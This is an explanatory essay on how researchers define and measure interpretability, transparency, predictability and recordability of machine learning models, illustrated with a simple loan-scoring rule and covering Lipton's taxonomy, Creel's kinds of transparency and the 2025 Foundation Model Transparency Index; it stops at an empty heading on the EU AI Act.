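# Defining and measuring interpretability, transparency and predictability in machine learning algorithms

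## What is there to understand about a learning algorithm?

In machine learning, a programmer supplies examples and a procedure for finding patterns in them, called the learning algorithm, instead of writing a decision rule by hand. The algorithm produces the rule, called the learned model, which turns inputs into outputs. Banks use learned models to score loan applicants, and courts use them to estimate who will be arrested again. These outputs affect people's lives, so lawmakers, customers and researchers ask that the algorithms be interpretable, transparent and predictable, and that their use leave a record someone can check afterwards. The meanings of these words overlap in ordinary speech, and researchers have not agreed on definitions either.

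In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe an imaginary bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because it withholds applicants' race from the algorithm. Yet its approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily. Someone then submits applications from ten real applicants whom a separate panel of human judges considers equally qualified, and the white applicants are approved while the black applicants are rejected.

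How hard the cause is to find depends on the kind of model the bank chose. If it is a complicated neural network, or the product of a genetic algorithm (random variation, then selection of the best performers), Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it may be nearly impossible to learn why, or even how, the model sorts applicants by race. A decision tree is much easier for a programmer to inspect. An auditor might find that the tree uses the addresses of applicants who were born in, or once lived in, poor areas. Address would then be a proxy for race, and the bank's precaution would have achieved little. Testing ten applicants was enough to expose the pattern without inspecting the model, but not to find its cause.

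### Linear models, decision trees and neural networks

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Take a lender that looks at two things only:

score = 2 × income in tens of thousands − 3 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone who scores 5 or more. An applicant with an income of 40,000 and one missed payment scores 8 − 3 = 5 and gets the loan. With a second missed payment, the score falls to 8 − 6 = 2 and the lender refuses. One missed payment cancels the points from 15,000 of income. In a learned model, the learning algorithm, not a manager, chooses the 2 and the 3 by fitting past loans. Weights found this way need to be read with some care. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that when inputs correlate strongly with one another, even the most basic fitting method can produce very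 different linear models that perform equally well.

A decision tree is a branching series of questions. A person starts at the top and follows the answers about the applicant down to a decision. The lender's rule can be written this way too. The first question is how many payments the applicant has missed. The second is whether their income reaches the required figure, which is 25,000 with no missed payments, 40,000 with one and 55,000 with two. The reader does no arithmetic, but each further missed payment needs its own branch, so the tree grows while the formula stays on one line. Trees are also unstable, meaning that a small change in the training data can produce a completely different tree. Rudin considers this an advantage, since an expert who has several equally accurate trees to choose from can pick the most readable. An auditor might take it as a warning that the same loans would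 have supported other trees besides the one under review.

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes a neuron as taking a weighted sum of its inputs, adding a constant and passing the result through an activation function, which acts as a threshold. The lender's scoring rule is a single neuron with weights of 2 and −3, a constant of −5, and an activation function that gives "approve" at zero or above. In the simplest networks, neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training starts from an initial set of weights, which the learning algorithm changes step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. A single neuron is easy to understand, but a network becomes hard to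 understand when it has millions or billions of weights and a loan officer has no name for the values that pass between its layers.

### Algorithm, model, run and system

An auditor who asks the bank for "the algorithm" could receive several different things. Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and the decision procedure that the learning produces.

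The learning algorithm is usually the easier of the two to obtain. In supervised learning, a common form, each training example includes the correct answer. For the lender, an example might be an old application and whether the borrower repaid. Researchers first choose a class of candidate functions, such as all linear rules with two inputs, and the learning algorithm searches that class for a function with a low average error on the examples. They then test the result on examples not used in training. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), a philosophical paper on AI in mathematics, describes the training of deep networks (those with many layers) as transparent in this sense. Public repositories hold well-maintained code for it, and students in a first course often must write the central step themselves.

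Stein and Raidl think this leaves a good deal unexplained, because a network's designers have full access to the learning process but may still not understand how the network learns. One of Stein and Raidl's examples is grokking, in which a network abruptly begins to do well on new cases long after it has fitted its training data. The two positions are compatible, because knowing every step of a procedure is different from understanding the course it takes from particular starting weights on particular data. Neither kind of knowledge would help much in the mortgage lawsuit, since the same training code would have produced a different model if given other loans.

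The bank applies the learned model to its customers. The scoring rule consists of two weights and a cut-off, while a network consists of a very long list of weights and the architecture that connects them. The mortgage auditor needs the learned model most, and this is where the choice between a tree and a network matters.

A run is one execution of the learned model on one input, on particular hardware and software. Creel distinguishes knowledge of a run from knowledge of the algorithm and of the code that implements it, and holds that a person can have one without the others. Suppose the applicant with one missed payment is refused. The formula is public, so anyone can confirm that it should have given 5. Only the details of that run would show that the input listed two missed payments instead of one.

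The model is also part of a wider system that includes the sources of the data, the forms and screens, and the people who act on the output. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) regard an automated decision as a process with human and technical parts that begins before the decision and extends beyond it. They argue that explanations of the model alone often provide too little information about the rest of the process.

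COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, shows how much can go wrong outside the model. It needs more than 130 items of information, many of which people type in from a questionnaire. Rudin calculates that if they mistype 1% of the items, more than half of the questionnaires will contain at least one error. (The figure is about 73% if the errors are independent.) Such errors have sometimes determined bail decisions, and even a perfect understanding of the model's weights would not reveal them. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to account for it themselves, but Rudin thinks many may not know this.

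### Four properties and the questions behind them

| Property | Question | Working definition |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Can I see it? | How far a system's workings are open to inspection |
| Interpretability | Can I understand it? | How well a given person can understand how a model reaches its outputs |
| Predictability | Can I tell what it will do? | How well a given observer can anticipate a system's behaviour, or its successes and failures, before it acts |
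| Recordability | Can I find out later what it did? | How completely someone can log a run or a training process, so as to reconstruct or repeat it |

We need to specify what "it" refers to in each of these questions. A bank can publish its learning algorithm and keep the learned model secret, or publish both and keep no record of individual runs. We also need to specify who "I" is. Anyone who can multiply can easily understand the scoring rule, but a statistician and a mortgage applicant will understand very different amounts of a tree with four hundred branches.

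Researchers offer several competing definitions of interpretability, and many writers use "transparent" to mean that people can both inspect and understand a system. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the word this way when they call a decision tree more transparent to inspection than a neural network. An auditor could have access to every weight of the network, so their meaning must include understanding.

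Bostrom and Yudkowsky list predictability as a separate demand and argue for it by analogy with the law. Under the principle of *stare decisis*, judges follow precedent wherever they can, which lets people write contracts knowing how the courts will treat them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky consider this predictability one of the law's main functions, though an engineer may think it perverse to tie future decisions to past ones when methods keep improving. They want algorithms that take over social functions to be predictable to the people they govern, which is a harder test than being predictable to engineers. The lender's rule passes this test if the lender publishes it. A borrower who earns 40,000 and has missed one payment can then tell, before applying, that missing another will disqualify them.

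"Recordability" is a little-used word with no settled technical meaning. Here it means only whether the material needed to review an automated decision process, and single decisions within it, can exist at all. The closest established terms are traceability and reviewability, and both require more. According to Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021), traceability requires establishing how a system worked, how it came into being and for what purpose. Under the OECD's AI principle *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, organisations should ensure that datasets, processes and decisions are traceable, so that others can analyse a system's outputs and get answers to their inquiries. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, summarises reviewability, a term from Cobbe and colleagues, as a method for deciding what to record at each stage of an automated decision process, from commissioning to later investigation,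 so that people can review single decisions and the process as a whole.

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between records *from* a system, such as logs of what users did and what the model returned, and records *about* it, such as design documents, training data, risk assessments and staff manuals. An organisation can have plenty of both and still be unable to check a decision. Brandes observes that organisations usually keep the inputs to a contested decision and its outcome, but less often record which rule applied, on whose authority and within what limits. For example, a loan file might read "income 40,000, two missed payments, refused". If the lender has since changed its weights or its cut-off, nobody can tell from the file whether the refusal followed the rule in force on the day.

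### Two senses of "black box"

In engineering, a black box is any device that people study only through its inputs and outputs. Critics of machine learning use the phrase as a complaint, and Rudin distinguishes two things they can mean by it. A model may be too complicated for any human to understand, or it may be proprietary and hidden from view, and some models are both.

Outsiders can try to analyse a complicated but public model piece by piece, because they at least know which variables it uses and what form it has, whereas they may not even be able to submit test cases to a simple but secret one. Rudin believes that COMPAS is a simple, secret model. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to approximate the COMPAS scores, found that its approximation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies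 that COMPAS appears not to be linear, and that it may not depend on race except through age and criminal history. If the formula had been public, outsiders could have quickly checked which inputs it uses.

Disclosure is the obvious remedy for a secret model, but it helps much less when nobody understands the model. If the imaginary bank used a large neural network and a court ordered it to hand over the weights, the auditor would have much the same trouble understanding them as the bank's own programmers. Each problem can also make the other worse. Rudin points out that a company that sells predictions has an incentive to make its model complicated, because competitors can easily reconstruct a secret model with very few terms.

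In aviation, a "black box" is a flight recorder, which helps investigators find out what happened. This meaning is nearly the opposite of the other two. *NovaFabric* (2026) uses it to describe a "black-box recorder" for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by calling models and other software tools. The design starts from what people want to know after an incident, including exactly what the agent did, whether anyone could have altered the record, and whether they can inspect or reproduce the run later.

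## What do researchers mean by interpretability?

An auditor who obtains a model's weights still has to understand them, and researchers disagree about what that requires. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers often called their models interpretable without defining the word, and concluded that it covers several distinct ideas. He distinguished three ways of understanding how a model works from after-the-fact explanations of its outputs.

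### Lipton's taxonomy

A model is *simulatable* if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The lender's scoring rule easily meets this definition, since a score takes two multiplications and a subtraction. What counts as a reasonable time is subjective, but Lipton thinks human thought is so limited that people can disagree about it by only a few orders of magnitude.

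How easy a decision tree is to understand depends on whether a person must follow one decision or grasp the whole model. A tree in which every applicant answers nine yes-or-no questions can contain 511 questions in all. A clerk can follow one applicant through it in a minute or two, but nobody could keep the whole tree in mind. Lipton therefore suggests two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed to produce a single output.

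A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The scoring rule is decomposable because anyone can explain what its 2 and its −3 are for. If the lender replaced "income" with an anonymous "factor 7", the arithmetic would be just as easy, but the rule would no longer be decomposable. Lipton also warns that weights can look more meaningful than they are. A model may associate flu vaccination with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The lender's −3 could also change if the model included existing debts.

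*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning algorithm. For linear models, researchers can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data they have not yet seen, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks. The proof is of limited use to a borrower, because training on next year's loans may produce a different solution.

Lipton groups these three ideas under "transparency", by which he means understanding the mechanism, not disclosing it. He uses them to dispute the common claim that linear models and trees are interpretable and neural networks are not. He argues that a large enough linear model or a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact network. For example, a network with two inputs, three neurons in the middle and one at the end has only 13 weights and constants, so a person with a calculator could run it in minutes. A linear model with 10,000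 inputs needs 10,000 multiplications for each applicant, which nobody would do by hand. The network is therefore easier to simulate. The linear model may still be easier to decompose, because each weight belongs to a named input, while the network's three middle values have no obvious names.

Post-hoc explanations include descriptions in words, pictures that highlight the important parts of an image, and similar past cases. They need not reveal how a model works. A loan officer gives a post-hoc explanation by writing "we refused you because of your second missed payment". Lipton points out that people explain their own decisions this way, although nobody can follow how their brains work. If such explanations make human decisions interpretable, then a black-box model with good post-hoc explanations is interpretable too.

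### Understanding the model alone

Rudin rejects that conclusion for high-stakes decisions. In *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Leblanc (2023) draws on her work to define interpretability as a given person's capacity to understand a model's decision process from the model alone, which excludes post-hoc explanations. Leblanc quotes Rudin's argument that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. Leblanc also borrows an analogy from Rudin and her co-authors, in which an estate agent says that a house's price comes from the roof and the backyard but does not say how.

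The scoring rule is its own explanation, so it meets this standard. But Leblanc thinks that even a model like this leaves out information, and illustrates this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look entirely different on a graph but produce almost the same fitted line. Similarly, someone who reads the lender's 2 and −3 cannot tell what pattern of past loans produced them, or which loans had the most influence.

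### Predicting results, understanding causes and learning about the world

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, call a method interpretable if a user can predict its results correctly and efficiently. Their own method summarises a dataset with typical examples (prototypes) and examples that the prototypes represent badly (criticisms). In a pilot study, people used different selections of examples to assign new items to groups, and Kim and colleagues report that the prototypes and criticisms helped. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, applies the definition to models: a model is interpretable if a well-informed person can consistently predict what it will do. Anyone who has the scoring formula can do this. Because the definition allows any way of arriving at the prediction,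 it comes close to making interpretability a kind of predictability.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, defines a model as interpretable to the extent that an observer can understand what caused its decision. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) adopts this definition and considers one model more interpretable than another if its decisions are easier to understand.

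Even with the scoring rule, it can be hard to identify the cause of a decision. Miller reviews research in philosophy and psychology and concludes that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant who earns 40,000 and has missed two payments. She would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment, or with 15,000 more in income. Both explanations are correct, so the lender has to choose which to give. Miller finds that people expect one or two selected causes, not the complete set, and that statistical generalisations don't satisfy them without a causal explanation. The applicant would probably not be content to hear that people with two missed payments default more often.

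Rudin uses "explanation" for an account of how a model works, not of how the world works. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, are more interested in the world. They define interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data, and they judge an interpretation by three standards:

- *Predictive accuracy* is how well the model fits the relationships in the data. If the scoring rule predicts repayment badly, its weights teach us little about borrowers.
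- *Descriptive accuracy* is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. The formula scores perfectly here because it is the model.
- *Relevancy* is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem they chose. An economist studying default may learn something from the −3 that is of no use to the applicant.

Murdoch and colleagues advise against interpreting weights that change when the data change slightly. They note that the relationships people extract in this way are generally not causal. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A doctor could understand the model perfectly and still harm asthmatic patients by using it to decide who needed treatment first.

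### A case where the definitions disagree

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a network of several million weights that makes the same decision as the formula for 99 of every 100 applicants. The loan officers keep the formula on a card and use it to predict the network's decisions.

The network is highly interpretable to these officers by Kim and colleagues' definition, because they predict its results quickly and nearly always correctly. But it is not simulatable in Lipton's sense, because nobody could work through its calculations. It is a black box by Leblanc's definition, and the card is only a simplified substitute that is wrong in one case in a hundred.

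We can't apply Miller's definition until we know why the network's decisions match the card's. The network might use income and missed payments, as the formula does, or it might rely on the applicant's address, which is correlated with both. If it relies on the address, the officers would predict its decisions well but be wrong about the causes of nearly all of them. Murdoch and colleagues would ask about the card's descriptive accuracy, which matching outputs can't establish either. The difference would matter a great deal to the mortgage applicants in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example, because the discrimination there came from the use of addresses.

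### Interpretable to whom?

Most of these definitions mention a person: Kim's user, Miller's observer, Leblanc's "given person" and Murdoch's audience. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) begin their definition of explainability with "Given a certain audience". They reason that the audience determines which details belong in an explanation and whether the explanation is clear.

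In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) distinguish six roles that people can have in relation to a machine learning system. One of their examples is a loan application.

| Role | In the loan example | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | The system's owners and developers | How to make it perform better |
| Operators | Staff who deal with customers | What to enter and what to pass on |
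| Executors | Senior staff who set the lending policy | Whether the outputs lead to good decisions |
| Decision-subjects | The applicant | Why the lender refused, and how to change or challenge that |
| Data-subjects | Earlier customers whose records trained the model | How their data affect decisions about other people |
| Examiners | Regulators and the ombudsman | Whether the system complies with the rules |

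These people need to understand different things. The applicant wants the reason for one decision, while a regulator looking for discrimination needs to know the pattern across many decisions. An earlier customer who asks the lender to delete her records may want to know that deleting them won't change a network's weights until someone retrains it.

Their interests can also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry about applicants gaming a system they understand too well. Lipton gives the example of FICO, an American credit-scoring company that has cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a close relative of the linear model. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio, one of the model's inputs, by asking for higher credit limits and spending no more than before. This raises their scores without making them better able to repay. A model that is easy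 for applicants to understand may therefore become less accurate once they act on what they know.

### Three levels of testing

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) loosely define interpretability as the ability to explain something or present it in terms a human can understand. (Been Kim also proposed the definition by prediction.) They complain that researchers tend to assume they will know interpretability when they see it, and propose three levels of evaluation.

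*Application-grounded* evaluation uses real users and real tasks. A lender's explanations would pass if, for example, the ombudsman's staff found more discriminatory refusals with them than without them. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want to know how much human-written explanations would have helped with the same task. These experiments are slow and expensive, but they directly test whether the system does what its designers built it to do.

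*Human-grounded* evaluation uses simpler tasks that lay people can do. An experimenter might ask volunteers to choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, volunteers are given an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not it is right. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and must say what would have to change for the output to be different. For example, a volunteer who had the scoring rule and saw "40,000, two missed payments, refused" could answer "one missed payment fewer".

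In *functionally-grounded* evaluation, the researcher computes a proxy for interpretability without involving people, such as the depth of a tree or the number of weights in a linear model. Mathematical definitions of interpretability belong at this level. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept proxies mainly where earlier experiments with people have validated them, but one validation may not be enough for every use. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and Kim involved people in choosing a model, and their results suggested that different proxies suit different tasks.

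### How often do researchers test with people?

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI in the Scopus database. Only 253 of them had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in their titles or abstracts. The team read those 253 papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested their method with people.

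The true figure is almost certainly higher than 0.7%, because a paper could include a good experiment without mentioning it in the abstract in one of the phrases that Suh and colleagues searched for. They say that even if their count were wrong by a factor of ten, the share would be only 7%. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh's team found. If all 607 belonged among the 18,254, the share would be about 3%. Smaller reviews that Suh and colleagues cite give very different figures. One found no tests with people in 23 workshop papers from 2017, another found them in 8 of 25 papers on reinforcement learning, and a third in about a fifth of 300 papers from leading conferences. Untested claims are the norm in all of these samples, but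 the 0.7% depends too much on the search terms to be a good estimate.

Many of the tests are also weak. Suh and colleagues found that 13 of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Many recruited students to evaluate tools intended for doctors, pilots or security experts. Some asked participants only whether an explanation was explainable, or compared it with an alternative that contained grammatical errors. Pičulin and colleagues report that most of the studies they analysed were hard to reproduce and far from real use. Most also did not compare explanations with a placebo (an explanation without real content) or with no explanation at all. Without such a comparison, researchers cannot tell whether people benefited from the explanation's content or just liked having an explanation.

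Application-grounded tests can give discouraging results. In AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), a research group describes working with experts on detecting fraud in online shopping and on matching papers to peer reviewers, and concludes that existing explanation methods were not useful for making decisions. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) recalls that around 2023 leading conferences published many new methods but far fewer papers on what the methods achieved in practice.

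### The case against interpretability

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and related words lack a precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical definition captures the concept. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, points out that defining an interpretable system as an understandable one does not help much. This definition leaves open what "understandable" means and whether people should understand the prediction, the workings that produced it or the reasons that justify it.

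Krishnan emphasizes the difference between causes and justifications. If we ask someone why they gave an answer, we do not want an account of how their neurons fired. She thinks that tracing an input through a neural network often gives us a similar kind of account. The problem also arises for much simpler models. A refused applicant can see from the scoring rule exactly what caused the refusal, but not why a missed payment should lower the score as much as a 15,000 drop in income.

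She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or preventing discrimination. They may be able to achieve these goals in other ways, which they overlook when they treat the lack of interpretability as the problem. One such alternative is the ten test applications that exposed the imaginary mortgage bank. Leblanc values interpretability but concedes that understanding how a model uses harmless-looking inputs is not enough to certify that it is fair, because those inputs may carry hidden information about race or sex, and that researchers mostly demonstrate fairness statistically. A later paper, *Justifiability and AI*, likewise recommends pursuing justifiability as a goal distinct from explanation.

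Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, are persuaded that other solutions exist, but deny that this is a reason to stop defining interpretability. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, reply that interpretability may have value in itself, or may be useful for many purposes at once, as money is. It would be odd to stop thinking about money just because people want it for the sake of other things. Krishnan herself says, in a statement quoted by Pedeferri, that her paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

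Doshi-Velez and Kim had already suggested that a system needs no explanation if its mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem and tested the system well enough to trust it. Their examples include sorting post and avoiding collisions between aircraft. They think explanation is necessary when people cannot fully specify what they want, for instance because nobody can list every way a system might be unsafe or unfair. Krishnan's argument is therefore strongest where someone can turn the goal into a test. The ten applications worked because the auditor already suspected racial discrimination, and they would not have exposed a bias that nobody had thought to look for.

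### An attempt to settle the terms for physics

Some fields have begun to set their own vocabulary. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) is a review written for a series on validation standards in particle physics, astrophysics and cosmology. The review uses "interpretability" for a model's structure, meaning that people can understand or approximate its inner workings. It uses "explainability" for the model's scientific content, meaning that people can connect what they have interpreted with existing knowledge of the subject.

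Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable with a different gravitational constant, because its form would be the same. Likewise, if the lender changed the −3 in the scoring rule to +3, the formula would remain equally interpretable, but it would be hard to reconcile with anything lenders know about borrowers. Gambhir and colleagues think the importance of each property depends on the work. Physicists who train a network as a fast substitute for a slow simulation can tolerate not understanding its workings, but they need to know where it stops being valid and to understand those limits in terms of the physics.

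In this scheme, explainability comes second and is harder to achieve, because a physicist must interpret some part or behaviour of a model before connecting it with physics. Erasmus and colleagues reverse this order. They hold that neural networks are already explainable by the standards philosophers apply to any scientific phenomenon, however complicated the explanation. For them, interpretation then turns an explanation into one that people can understand more easily. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define interpretability as a passive characteristic of a model and explainability as what the model actively does to clarify its workings. Beisbart and Räz would treat the two words as synonyms.

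Gambhir and colleagues say that their definitions follow common usage in AI, but acknowledge that it is an open question whether the definitions are good. One difficulty is that they classify proprietary language models as neither interpretable nor explainable because users have no access to them, which makes interpretability depend partly on what a company discloses. By that reasoning, even the lender's two-weight formula would be uninterpretable to its customers while the lender kept it secret.

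## What does it take for an algorithm to be transparent?

People use "transparency" to mean both disclosure and understanding, but disclosing a network like the imaginary mortgage bank's would not make it understandable. A court can order a bank to disclose its model and quickly check whether it has complied, but it can't order understanding in the same way because understanding also depends on the reader. Lipton means understanding when he calls a model transparent, while lawmakers and the researchers who rate companies mostly mean disclosure.

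### Knowing the algorithm, the code and the run

Creel defines transparency as knowledge, so her account falls under the understanding sense of transparency. She asks what skilled people with full access to a program can still fail to know about it, leaving aside cases where companies keep the program secret or users lack training. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency.

*Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn its inputs into outputs. Climate models often lack it. Scientists build them from smaller models of clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation, and adding a new part often requires a kludge, a local fix that has no basis in theory but gets the program working again. After many kludges, the program may no longer follow the algorithm its builders would describe.

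*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same mathematical model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results. They found coding errors that other cosmologists had not noticed. Users knew what the software was supposed to calculate, but not that the code calculated it slightly wrongly.

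*Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened in a particular run of a program, including the hardware and input data it used. For example, when astronomers send telescopes up on balloons to measure radiation left over from the early universe, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. To find this error, the astronomers need to know about the hardware and the state of the stored data during that run, because the error doesn't appear in the algorithm or the code.

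The philosopher Paul Humphreys suggested that people who can break a program down into acceptable steps will also come to understand the algorithm. Creel thinks a person can have any of the three kinds of knowledge without the others, and replies that although anyone can in principle trace a program step by step, tracing a long one could take more than a lifetime, and the person might still not see how the steps work together. Someone who has an image and the weights of a small neural network can follow every neuron's response and correctly predict how the network will classify the image, but they still may not know why it gets the answer right or how much each neuron contributed.

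### Secrecy, lack of skill and scale

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* identifies three sources of opacity. Companies and governments keep algorithms secret. Many people lack the technical skill to read them. Machine learning is also opaque in itself, because it optimises over so many variables that its calculations do not resemble human reasoning. Creel's three kinds of transparency all deal with difficulties that remain even when an algorithm is public and its readers have the skill to read it.

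Each source needs a different remedy:

| Source of opacity | In the mortgage case | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The bank refuses to show anyone its model | Disclosure to the public or to an inspector |
| Lack of technical skill | The applicant receives the code but cannot read it | Training, a plain-language account, or an expert who works for the applicant |
| Scale of machine learning | The bank's own programmers cannot tell why the network refused her | A simpler model, or tools that make part of the complicated one understandable |

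A remedy does little if it doesn't address the reason an algorithm is opaque. A programming course would not help an applicant whose bank refuses to disclose anything. The bank's programmers already have the weights, so disclosure would not help them.

LIME is one of two tools Creel describes for dealing with scale. It fits a simple linear model to a complicated model's outputs for cases similar to the one in question. It might show a doctor that a diagnosis of flu depended mostly on sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue. Creel counts this as functional transparency for that one decision, though the diagnostic system itself doesn't use the linear model. LIME would therefore be of limited use to an engineer looking for a fault inside the system.

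The other tool is visualisation. Google researchers repeatedly altered images of random noise to look more like what a network recognised as a dumbbell. The results showed dumbbells with arms attached, and the researchers suspected that the training images had never included a dumbbell without someone lifting it. Creel classifies this as run transparency because it reveals something about the training data. The classification is awkward because the arms are a pattern across many training images, not an event in one execution of the model.

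### Scoring companies on what they disclose

Disclosure is easier to measure than understanding, because a scorer only has to check whether a company has published an answer to a given question. The best-known attempt to measure disclosure covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third and most recent edition of this index.

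The team begins with 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 are "upstream" and concern what goes into a model, such as the five largest sources of licensed data or the energy used in the final training run. Another 30 concern the model and its release, including whether the company publishes the weights and whether it reports how far its training data overlap with the tests used to measure the model's abilities. The last 36 are "downstream" and cover the model's use and effects, including the number of users and the company's protection for whistleblowers.

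The team then gathers information. In 2025 it contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to submit reports on their own practices. It compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, from public documents. An AI agent searched the same kinds of sources. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant material that the human researchers had missed, and for an average of eight it missed material that they had found. People had to check its findings because some only looked relevant.

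Two team members independently score each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions in 2025 and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then sees its draft scores and can respond. These exchanges raised the average score by 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. A company that puts effort into the process can therefore score considerably higher than an equally open one that ignores it. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that effort considerably influences the scores.

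The average score in 2025 was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. On average, companies earned 49% of the downstream points, 46% of the model points and 27% of the upstream points. Midjourney and Mistral earned no upstream points. No company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a good test result comes from a model having seen the questions.

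| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents that the team collected |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven reports from companies, six from the team |

The average score fell from 58 to 41, but the two figures are hard to compare. The team kept only nine of the old indicators unchanged, and 55 of the new ones had no predecessor. It also made some standards stricter. A company could once earn a point with a vague description of what its model can do, such as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Stanford HAI also tells readers to bear the new criteria in mind in *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. The mix of companies changed too. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI)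 averaged under 22 points, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49.

Some of the decline in scores reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and stricter indicators alone probably don't explain that drop, because Amazon lost only two points under the same changes.

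A high score also needs careful reading because minor and substantial disclosures can count equally. Naming the company that supplied the computers, which nine of the 13 companies did, earns one point, the same as describing the training data well enough for outsiders to replicate them. A developer that rents its computers can earn the point for energy use by stating that it does not have the figure and naming the supplier that does.

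Publishing a model's weights also earns only one point. DeepSeek scored 32, even though anyone can download its model and experiment on it. Writer, which sells access to its model but keeps the weights private, finished in the top three. An auditor who wanted to inspect a learned model would be better off with DeepSeek's. The Index measures how open companies are about their whole business, so IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that anyone understands how IBM's model reaches its outputs.

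### Different levels for different people

The Index gives each company a single total, regardless of who wants the information. IEEE 7001, which the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021 as a standard for autonomous systems, has separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. A care robot could reach level 4 for investigators but only level 1 for the person it looks after.

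The levels are testable because each one requires something an assessor can look for. For users, level 1 requires information about how the system works, with examples of how it will behave. Level 2 requires interactive training material that covers the same things. At level 3, users can ask the system why it just did something. At level 4, they can ask what it would do in a situation they describe. In the loan example, this would let an applicant find out whether one fewer missed payment would have changed the decision. At level 5, the system explains its behaviour continuously.

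This approach brings disclosure closer to understanding because it starts from what a particular group needs to know. But an assessor who confirms that a robot answers "why" questions still needs to test separately whether its answers are faithful, meaning that they match what determined its behaviour.

### What the EU AI Act requires

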